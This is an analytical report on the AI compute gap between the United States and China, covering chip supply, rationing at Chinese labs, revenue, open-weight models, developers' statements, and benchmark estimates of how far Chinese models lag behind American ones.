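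Many agents can also work on one problem at the same time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. A single agent would need a century to work that many hours. The agents may have built on earlier work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

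A project of this kind probably does not need very many chips. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, 10,000 agents would need about 4,500 H100e at ChinaTalk's rate. A very large model would run more slowly and need more chips, but even ten times as many would be only about half of what Huawei has at Horinger. A Chinese laboratory with an equally good model could therefore probably run one such project. American laboratories could run many more at once while also serving their customers.

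The remaining use is AI research, where models write code and analyse experiments as part of the feedback loop that Anthropic describes. Of the four uses, this is the only one that would widen the gap in the models themselves. But the experiments that models propose also need chips. If a laboratory runs ten times as many models doing research without adding chips for experiments, it may mostly end up with more experiments waiting to run.

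Training also involves inference, because reinforcement learning runs the model many times on each task. Chips that are good only at running models can therefore still help improve them.

### Why the gap is smaller for running models

Running a model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, so older Nvidia chips and Chinese chips are less of a disadvantage in inference than in training. Analysts can show the difference by converting chips into B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300s that could do the same work. The B300 is the most powerful chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, worth about 2.5 H100e in arithmetic. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares chips with the B300 on both processing performance and memory bandwidth. The two measures give very different results for the chips China has.

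| Chip | Arithmetic speed compared with a B300 | Memory bandwidth compared with a B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 40% | 60% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 31% | 40% |
| Nvidia H20 | 6% | 50% |

A forecast from early 2026 estimated that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents for training that year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000, but about 670,000 for inference. The training figure is close to the capacity of one American site, the campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which will hold more than 300,000. Chips that China rents would add to these totals.

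In the forecast, H200s supply about 60 percent of the training total and Huawei's legally made chips about 25 percent, with smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad supplying the rest. Memory bandwidth accounts for only part of the doubling. With the ratios in the table, this mix of chips would come to roughly 440,000 B300-equivalents, so the figure of 670,000 also depends on other assumptions. The forecast was also conditional on China receiving the H200s. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had been unable to ship either the H20 or the H200 to China, and without H200s the training figure would fall to about 130,000.

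The H20 is the extreme case because it combines a slow processor with fast memory. All the H20s that China bought equal about 90,000 B300s in arithmetic but about 750,000 in memory bandwidth. For serving users, these older chips, which the 2026 forecast does not include, may therefore be more useful than everything China was expected to acquire that year.

The way Chinese companies use their chips fits these numbers. Tom's Hardware finds that domestic chips are worse than Nvidia's for training but are starting to compete in inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* similarly reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are only beginning to train them. But even in memory bandwidth, where the gap is narrower, Epoch forecasts that Nvidia will lead Huawei by about 30 to 1 in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese memory.

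### Rationing in China

By November 2026 DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, was rationing inference, although ChinaTalk had suggested in April that China might have ample compute for inference and too little for training. On 16 November users of DeepSeek's free app and website reported new limits, which the company attributed in its notices to insufficient computing power. According to 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), some people used up their daily allowance in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the longest single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped users from continuing long conversations that had been idle for a week, or in some cases for three days. Its services had had at least five partial outages or faults since the start of October, including one that lasted five hours.

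东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) calls the November limits the first on free users since DeepSeek's founding, but it also mentions narrower ones in May, when the company restricted repeated requests and some file uploads. The May limits were mainly meant to stop people from running automated programs through free accounts, while the November limits affected ordinary heavy users, such as people revising a thesis or keeping up a role-play for weeks.

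Limits on a free product are weak evidence of a severe shortage, because there is no price to hold down demand. DeepSeek kept separate rules for its paid developer service, and it does not sell a subscription to app users who would pay for one. It also gives most of its chips to research. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its compute for training, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. If the split is 70 to 30, moving a seventh of the training compute to inference would raise DeepSeek's serving capacity by a third. The company lacks the compute to do everything it wants, but it has chosen to let free users bear much of the shortage.

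第一财经 also points to rising demand. Weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, grew from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November. But other companies can host DeepSeek's open models and sell access to them there, so some of the added use probably ran on their chips rather than DeepSeek's.

The evidence from Z.ai is stronger, because Z.ai turned away people who wanted to pay. *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (吕, 2026) reports that the company limited the number of subscriptions to its programming service when demand surged, and reopened sales on 31 July after adding capacity. In April it had stopped renewing older plans that had no weekly limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026). The new plans give each subscriber a fixed number of credits and charge fewer credits at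 off-peak times, including all weekend. Z.ai would have little reason to offer this off-peak discount if it had spare chips at busy hours.

*Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Z.ai also raised the monthly price of its Pro plan from 149 yuan to 538 yuan (about $79). The increase is harder to interpret than the limit on subscriptions, because Z.ai's gross margin on selling access to its models was only about 19 percent in 2025, so it had reason to charge more even with plenty of chips.

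### Rationing in the United States

American companies were short of chips too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight market in which the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent in the first months of the year. In October, TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collected complaints from subscribers to American programming tools, including one who said a small task had used a fifth of the monthly allowance on a $200 plan. These complaints are weak evidence of a chip shortage, because the site draws on Reddit posts and a small allowance may reflect the price of a model more than a lack of chips. The rise in rental prices is better evidence that demand exceeded supply.

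Demand for AI grew so fast in 2026 that Chinese laboratories would probably have had to ration some services even without export controls. Rationing in China therefore does not by itself show that the controls caused the shortage.

A clearer difference is in how companies could respond. In the spring Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has nearly four times the compute of Horinger, and about a third as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. No Chinese laboratory could find that much spare capacity at home. But Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year, more than China's six leading AI companies together earn from AI, so a Chinese laboratory would also have struggled to afford the deal.

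### From revenue to more compute

If companies spend what they earn from inference on more chips, an early advantage in serving customers can grow. The American figures fit this pattern. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, which projects their latest sales over a full year, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, and reports suggest that its spending on compute then doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

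Investors are also paying for part of the expansion in compute because they expect the revenue to follow. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than its annualised revenue of about $40 billion.

Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. 张 gives the annualised figures behind this comparison: about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax.

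The comparison somewhat understates the Chinese total, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion from all AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about $7.3 billion a year. Using that figure instead would raise the six companies' share to about 15 percent. ByteDance also earns money from AI indirectly, for example when studios make short dramas with its video model and buy ads for them on its platform.

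Scarce chips explain some of the difference in revenue. Z.ai lost sales when it limited subscriptions, and frequent outages at DeepSeek presumably drive some customers elsewhere. But low prices and business choices also matter, and more chips would not directly change either. About 6 percent of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, close to ChatGPT's 5 percent, but Chinese subscriptions are cheaper. Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12) a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. DeepSeek has about 130 million monthly users but doesn't sell them a subscription.

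Chinese companies can also raise money before they earn it. DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in October, and Yicai (第一财经) says the market expects most of it to go into computing infrastructure. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates China's AI buildout at 15 to 20 percent of American investment, which is higher than Chinese companies' share of revenue. Low revenue has therefore weakened the cycle in China but has not stopped it.

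### Running Chinese models on foreign chips

Open weights let Chinese models reach more users than Chinese chips could serve. A customer in Europe, for example, can use a Chinese model through an American cloud company without using any chip that a Chinese company owns or rents.

Many developers now use Chinese models. In one week of September, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Fortune (2026) reports that at one point in July the five most-used models there were all Chinese. These figures overstate Chinese models' share of the world market because many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy directly from those companies rather than through OpenRouter. The figures also do not show whose chips ran the models.

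Z.ai's release of GLM 5.3 Flash shows how publishing a model's weights can shift the work of running it to other companies. Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August and published its weights the same day. Other companies began selling access within hours, and by 15 September Z.ai had 26 competitors, eight of them cheaper. In those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 percent. Total use of the model grew by 17 percent, but the load on Z.ai's own service fell by 70 percent. This freed a good deal of capacity for a company that had recently been turning away subscribers.

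It also cost Z.ai most of the revenue from that traffic. Epoch estimates that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. 虎嗅's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), citing Rhodium's research, reports that cloud companies that host Chinese open models usually pay the developer no licence fee. OpenAI, by contrast, receives part of the revenue when its models run on Microsoft's cloud, which may add about 25 percent to the compute that serves them.

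Chinese laboratories are now trying to get similar terms. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July under a licence that requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year. Moonshot is seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to a Reuters report that 张 cites. Z.ai has a revenue-sharing agreement with Amazon. If such deals spread, Chinese laboratories could earn money from American chips without importing or renting them. But Moonshot's licence may be hard to enforce, because American copyright law may not protect weights produced by an automated process, and it is difficult to trace who is using a model.

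Open models could also help China in a way that revenue figures don't measure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that they make AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robotics, where China's large manufacturing base gives it an advantage. But most of this use takes place in China, and any of it that needs a data centre competes with DeepSeek's users for the same chips.

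Foreign companies that host a Chinese lab's models can serve customers abroad in its place, and those customers can pay to run long reasoning or thousands of agents on the hosts' chips. The lab must still find chips for its own research. To run 10,000 agents on its next model before release, for example, it must own the chips, rent them, or divert them from serving its users.

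## What Chinese developers say about chip shortages

Chinese developers know better than outside analysts whether they can get enough chips for their research. Several have said they cannot, while executives at Huawei, which sells chips, have played down the problem. All of them have interests at stake, so the value of each statement depends on who made it, to whom, and what the speaker stood to gain.

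### July 2024 to January 2026

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made the best-known statement about the shortages in a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, which ChinaTalk translated. Asked about fundraising, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had little reason to exaggerate for investors, because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for DeepSeek and he had no plans to raise money. That funding also makes his remark weak evidence about laboratories without similar backing.

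Other parts of the interview suggest that DeepSeek lacked more than chips. Liang estimated that China's best model designs and training methods needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, and that poorer use of data doubled the requirement again. Fixing both problems would therefore help a Chinese laboratory as much as quadrupling its chips. He also said that China definitely had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people. Any DeepSeek researcher with an idea could use the training cluster without approval, which suggests that chips for small experiments were not very scarce there in mid-2024.

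The head of Huawei's cloud business, by contrast, argued in the same month that people should abandon the idea that China cannot lead in AI without advanced chips, according to Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*. He based this partly on the claim that phones and industrial devices are too small to do much AI work themselves and need help from data centres, a service his business sells. In November 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus of computing power, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. He was speaking to coaches and winners from an international programming contest, according to the company's minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). So far the prediction has been wrong for Huawei itself, which postponed foreign sales of its AI chips ten months later because it could not meet demand at home.

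DeepSeek raised the subject again in December 2025, in its technical paper on the V3.2 model. It wrote that V3.2 has narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and proposed to fix this by using more compute in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This explanation is more specific than Liang's, and DeepSeek gave it to other researchers, who could test the model themselves. But DeepSeek also listed two other weaknesses without attributing either to compute. V3.2 has to write more than its rivals to reach answers of the same quality, and it does worse on the most complex tasks.

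In January 2026 several leading Chinese developers spoke at a conference in Beijing. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese), warned that China's success with open models might be misleading and that the gap with America might be widening. His remark was about the size of the gap more than its cause. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba was stretched thin and used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, named China's lack of advanced lithography as one obstacle, but he also thought that too few people in China were willing to take risks on new kinds of research.

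### The DeepSeek investor meeting

Liang gave a much fuller account in 2026, when he spent about four hours with investors during DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript when Zhang reported on its contents in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

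The transcript is probably genuine, though not accurate in every word. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify it, but their sources said that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. He would be less likely to react that way if the reports were completely invented. The transcript's mistakes also look like speech-recognition errors. In one passage, an investor asks about reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS", which makes little sense unless the words are misheard versions of Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models. Momentum Works (2026), which published part of the discussion in English, took "MIS" for the name of DeepSeek's own training software.

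The English translation from the news company 36Kr misstates how much DeepSeek raised. The Chinese text that Sinocism (2026) prints beside its own translation gives the total as more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself.

In the transcript, Liang attributes every difference between China and the United States, including differences in talent, models and applications, to computing power. He says the people who stayed in China are as clever as those who left, but with fewer chips they run fewer experiments and so learn less. He also says that DeepSeek sets the size of its models by calculating what its chips can train, rather than by deciding what size would be good enough. In his view, American talk of scaling reaching its limits does not apply to China, where nobody has had enough compute to get near them.

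Liang puts DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If each is roughly equivalent to an H100, DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of the compute that ChinaTalk found available to all Chinese companies. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI had about 33 times as much compute as DeepSeek at the end of 2025. Liang's statement that DeepSeek works with about a twentieth of the compute of its American rivals could therefore understate the gap.

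The figure of 20,000 is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' earlier estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had about 50,000 chips from the H100's generation. High-Flyer's own use may explain some of the difference, as may H20s, which count for much less in H100 equivalents. But DeepSeek also has a reason to undercount, since it may not want to disclose chips that it was not supposed to have. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points to a passage in which Liang says that the big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant" ones.

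### Money that Liang could not spend

The best evidence that chips held DeepSeek back more than money did is Liang's account of trying to buy them. He says he would pay a premium to turn the whole 50 billion yuan into Nvidia chips within six months, but he does not believe he can find that many at a reasonable price. He says DeepSeek's purchasing department would be doing extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. By his figures, a new server earns back its cost in about ten months, while money in the bank earns around 2 percent a year. With those returns, a company would not leave most of its cash in the bank if it could get the chips and had work for them.

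Liang's claim about the largest models is less convincing. He says the biggest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions in the best Chinese ones, but American companies do not publish these numbers, so his figure is presumably a guess. He estimates that training such a model would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and says DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent everything it had raised.

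At ordinary prices, DeepSeek could probably afford the chips. At about $40,000 each, 50,000 of the Nvidia chips would cost $2 billion. At the $20,000 that Epoch assumed for a 950DT, 200,000 Ascends would cost $4 billion. Networks, buildings and black-market premiums would add a lot to either sum, but DeepSeek had $7.4 billion. It lacked a seller for that many chips. Huawei had allocated it about 16,000 Ascend 950s, 8 percent of the number Liang said he needed.

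Elsewhere in the transcript, Liang gives a better reason for not attempting such a model. He says a Chinese laboratory could force through one very large training run but could not do enough research beforehand. This is consistent with how OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax divided their research spending. He expected that even with the chips due in the following months, DeepSeek would have only enough chips for more experiments on models of the size it already had.

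Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one GB300 is fair for running models but understates how many Ascends are needed for training. At Cunningham's estimated ratio for training, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends for the run Liang described, more than all the 950DTs that Epoch expected Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's chips would be more useful for serving customers. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paid services processed 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026, and that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle this load as well as much of the later-stage training. DeepSeek could then keep more of its Nvidia chips for research.

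Another Chinese laboratory soon did better than one would expect from Liang's account. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, uses 104 billion parameters at a time, according to Cunningham. Liang hoped to start training a model of about 150 billion at the end of 2026. Moonshot faces the same export controls, and its latest funding round raised $3.5 billion, less than half as much as DeepSeek's. The controls may explain why neither company can train a model with 800 billion active parameters, but they cannot by themselves explain why DeepSeek's models were smaller than Moonshot's.

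### Liang's estimates of the lag

Liang gives several estimates of how far DeepSeek trails the American leaders, all within a few sentences. He starts with 12 months, changes this to 12 to 18 months, and offers 6 to 12 months as an alternative. He then says the simple version is that DeepSeek is two years behind with a twentieth of the compute, before changing the two years to one to two. Zhang's news report gives the gap as 12 to 18 months, which makes Liang sound more certain than he was.

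The formula from the discussion of scaling can show which of these answers fit Liang's estimate of a twentyfold gap in compute. If both sides' training compute grows fivefold a year, a lag of 12 to 18 months implies that developers learn to get between 1.5 and 4 times as much from the same compute each year, which is close to most published estimates. A six-month lag would require an 80-fold improvement each year, and a two-year lag would require efficiency to fall. The middle of his range is therefore consistent with compute explaining the whole lag, but this does not prove that it does, because other combinations of compute and efficiency would give the same lag and his twentyfold figure is a round number. Outside measurements of the lag depend on the benchmark, but are a better guide to its length than his impressions.

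Liang was also optimistic about closing the gap. DeepSeek aims to cut its lag to three to six months while still using a fraction of the American compute. When an investor asked whether Chinese hardware would catch up in time for AGI, Liang said that Chinese models could roughly match foreign ones within a year or two and might replace them in 2026. He was referring to the current kind of AI, which he does not consider AGI, and a replacement need not be as good as the best models. Even so, his optimism is hard to reconcile with a two-year lag caused solely by a chip shortage that he expected to last until at least 2028.

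### The other shortages he describes

Liang's claim that everything comes down to compute is stronger than the rest of the transcript supports. Right after making it, he says Chinese companies are short of compute both because they cannot buy the chips and because they invest much less capital than American companies. More chips on the market would solve the first problem, but poorer laboratories would still have less to invest.

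He also thinks that China wastes compute by spreading it among too many companies. In the version that Momentum Works published, he says that America has perhaps three companies building leading models, while China has far too many doing the same work. He expects the number to fall to three or four as the others find that the business is not very profitable. Concentration could give the remaining companies much more compute. A tenth of the compute available to Chinese companies in early 2026 would have been about 285,000 H100e, 14 times what Liang said DeepSeek had and nearly as much as Anthropic rents at Colossus 1. DeepSeek's shortage is therefore partly a result of how China divides its chips, and is not a reliable measure of the shortage in the country as a whole. Even Huawei's chips went mainly to others, with the big internet companies receiving about ten times as many as DeepSeek,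 by Liang's account.

He first says that DeepSeek cannot afford as much data annotation, the work of writing and grading high-quality examples for models to learn from, as American companies can. Expert annotation costs about the same in China as in America, so about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing it themselves. Later, when an investor asks whether the new money will help, he says that the bottleneck is time, rather than money or chips. American laboratories started earlier, while Chinese ones had worked on annotation seriously for only about six months and were already expanding as fast as they could. He expects the problem to be largely solved within a year.

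The answers may refer to different periods, since the first describes a company that had just raised outside money. But both answers conflict with his claim that compute explains every difference in model quality. He tells the investors that, at this stage, solving AI's problems comes down to annotating data. If he is right, some of the American lead comes from an early start in work that needs few chips.

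Much the same is true of continual learning, which Liang considers the next big step. It would let a model keep learning from experience, as a new employee does. Nobody has found a method that works, and he says looking for one takes ideas and very few chips. He compares the search to a lucky dip that anyone can enter. Once someone found a method, a laboratory would presumably need many more chips to apply it at full scale, and the companies with the most compute would again have an advantage.

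He expects even DeepSeek's revenue from business customers to be limited in the end by their demand for the current generation of AI, not by how many chips DeepSeek has to serve them. The rationing that followed in November suggests that he underestimated demand, at least from users of the free app.

| Activity at DeepSeek | What limits it, according to Liang |
|---|---|
| Training larger models | Chips |
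| Experiments, and the experience researchers gain from them | Chips |
| High-quality annotated data | Cost in one answer, time in another |
| Continual learning | A method that nobody has found |
| Sales to businesses | Customers' demand, in the long run |

### Motives for exaggerating and denying a shortage

Chinese developers have reasons both to complain about chip shortages and to deny them. A developer that complains can excuse a model that trails its rivals, support a request for government subsidies, and tell investors what their money would buy. But customers want a supplier that will not run out of capacity, and many Chinese executives would like to show that American controls have failed. Publicly blaming the controls also gives officials in Washington a reason to keep them.

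Huawei's denials deserve little weight for these reasons. Eric Xu's later admission that Huawei is short of supply is more believable than Ren's forecast, because admitting a shortage could send customers elsewhere.

Parts of the DeepSeek transcript are credible for a similar reason. People raising money do not usually tell investors that they cannot spend what they already have. The remark about noncompliant chips could have gotten DeepSeek in trouble with the American authorities. Liang seems to have expected privacy, since the host asked the audience not to share sensitive figures, including the number of chips. His line about being two years behind on a twentieth of the compute deserves more suspicion, because it turns a weakness into a boast about DeepSeek's efficiency, and he himself calls it a narrative he wants to rewrite.

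DeepSeek's later fundraising is compatible with Liang's claim that he had more money than he could spend, because a company can have good reason to raise money even when it cannot buy all the chips it wants. Fan and Li report that the second round was to bring in at least another 10 billion yuan, partly to pay for more computing capacity. Liang may have expected chips to become easier to find. He also describes losing his team as DeepSeek's greatest risk, and says that the first round greatly reduced that risk because employees' share options were now worth a lot.

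DeepSeek and Alibaba compete for the same customers and fund their research differently, yet both have said that a lack of compute holds their research back, which adds some weight to the claim. Lin's remark was also awkward for his employer, since Alibaba rents out computing power and would not want customers to think it was running short. But these companies all trail the American leaders and can all blame a lack of compute, so their statements are not fully independent. Z.ai's decision to turn away paying subscribers is better evidence, because it cost the company revenue. Tencent and Alibaba added warnings of their own in November 2026, after Washington restricted the use of data centres abroad.

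### Wanting chips and being held back by them

Nearly every AI company would buy more chips at a reasonable price, including OpenAI, which already has far more than any Chinese lab. A company's wish for more chips therefore does not show that chips are its binding constraint.

Liang's account supports that stronger claim only for training larger models at DeepSeek. In mid-2026 the company had money it could not spend and researchers it considered good enough, but it lacked the chips. Liang says chips are not the limit for annotation or continual learning. His account also can't be extended to laboratories with less money. Z.ai's disclosed research budget for compute was less than a tenth of the 20 billion yuan that Liang hoped to spend on chips in a year, so a company of that size could run out of money before it ran out of chips to buy.

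Liang does not think the shortage will decide who reaches AGI either. Elsewhere in the meeting, he says that DeepSeek lacks neither money nor resources. This would contradict his remarks about compute unless he means that DeepSeek has enough to succeed eventually, which seems likely because he adds that as long as the team stays together, other setbacks would delay it by about a year at most. He expects China's chip production to remain a bottleneck through 2028 but probably not five years from now. A delay of that length would matter little to a government that expects AI to transform economies and armies over decades, but it could matter a great deal to one that shares Anthropic's expectation of transformative AI by 2028.

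## How far Chinese models trail, and what the lag shows

Liang's guesses at DeepSeek's lag ranged from six months to two years. Outside analysts who tested the models in 2026 estimated that the best Chinese models were two to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of the variation in their estimates comes from using different tests.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI has tracked the lag since 2023. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch defines the lag on any day as the time since an American model first scored more than one point higher than that day's best Chinese model. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. When the data end in December 2025,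 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In CAISI's version, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so V4 Pro would solve about 7 percent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it eight months behind.

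CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a similar method on a model released that June. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, so it lagged by six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest lags, using the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it counts the days between the first public sale of a closed model that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Any lag series has this sawtooth shape, rising by a day each day and dropping when a new model appears.

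The table also includes an earlier comparison from SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which gave DeepSeek V3 a composite score of 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5.

| Date | Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A Chinese model first passes GPT-4 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 nearly matches GPT-4o | 7 months | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 4 months | Raschka |
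| December 2025 | No Chinese model has passed o3 | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 3 months | Raschka |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months | Raschka |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to the frontier on 23 October, the day it went on sale. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its separate Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and the best models from OpenAI and Google, all at 53. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Newer American models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, explain some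 of the change. The rest may come from changes Artificial Analysis makes to the tests between versions of the index. Raschka's figures also leave out Chinese models with private weights.

### Why the choice of tests matters

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey, says the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Stanford measures the gap in benchmark percentages, and its size varies greatly from test to test. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 34 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

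Developers' own results tend to look better than independent ones. V4 Pro trailed American models by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but by eight months in tests by CAISI, which had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

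Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's questions can leak into the model's training data. Many public tests have also become too easy to show differences between the best models. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 98 percent to 95 on one mathematics test but trailed it by 42 percent to 80 on PortBench.

PortBench is private, but secrecy is probably not the only reason Chinese models do badly on it. Kimi K3 also struggled with ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Yet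 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had just beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's top public models at building the visible parts of websites. Chinese models seem to be furthest behind on long, difficult tasks, which matter most for AI agents.

### A small lag beside a large compute gap

A lag of a few months looks surprisingly short given that the United States has five to ten times as much compute as China. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026* reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that differences in compute had not widened closed models' lead over open ones.

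Harder tests resolve much of the puzzle. They show a lag of eight months, which at current growth rates implies, by the formula given earlier, an American compute advantage of between 6 and 14 to 1. That fits the estimates of the compute gap. But K3's lag of 95 days on Raschka's measure would imply an advantage of only two or three to one. If that measure is the better guide, something other than compute must be helping Chinese laboratories.

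One possibility is that Chinese laboratories put a larger share of their chips into training. DeepSeek devotes 70 percent to training and OpenAI about half, a difference that would reduce a tenfold gap in total compute to about sevenfold in training compute. Concentrating compute on a single flagship model would help further, but China has spread its chips among many companies, so a typical Chinese laboratory may be further behind its American rivals in compute than the national ratio suggests.

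Having many laboratories helps keep China's measured lag short, because the lag is based on whichever Chinese model is best at the time. In CAISI's evaluations, the leading Chinese model came from Moonshot in November 2025 and from DeepSeek the following April, and by July 2026 Z.ai and then Moonshot had taken the lead. No single laboratory had to keep up with the frontier all year. But America also has several leading laboratories, so this can explain only part of the short lag.

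Published research helps followers too, but Moonshot got K3 close to the frontier partly by building a larger and more expensive model, not through efficiency alone, as one would expect if compute matters. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts K3's cost per task at $0.94, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far above V4 Pro's $0.04.

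American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, and lag measurements usually count only public releases. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has not released to the public, scored 57 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. GPT-5.5, the best public model in that comparison, scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. If American laboratories typically wait three months longer than Chinese ones to release a finished model, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

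### How distillation works

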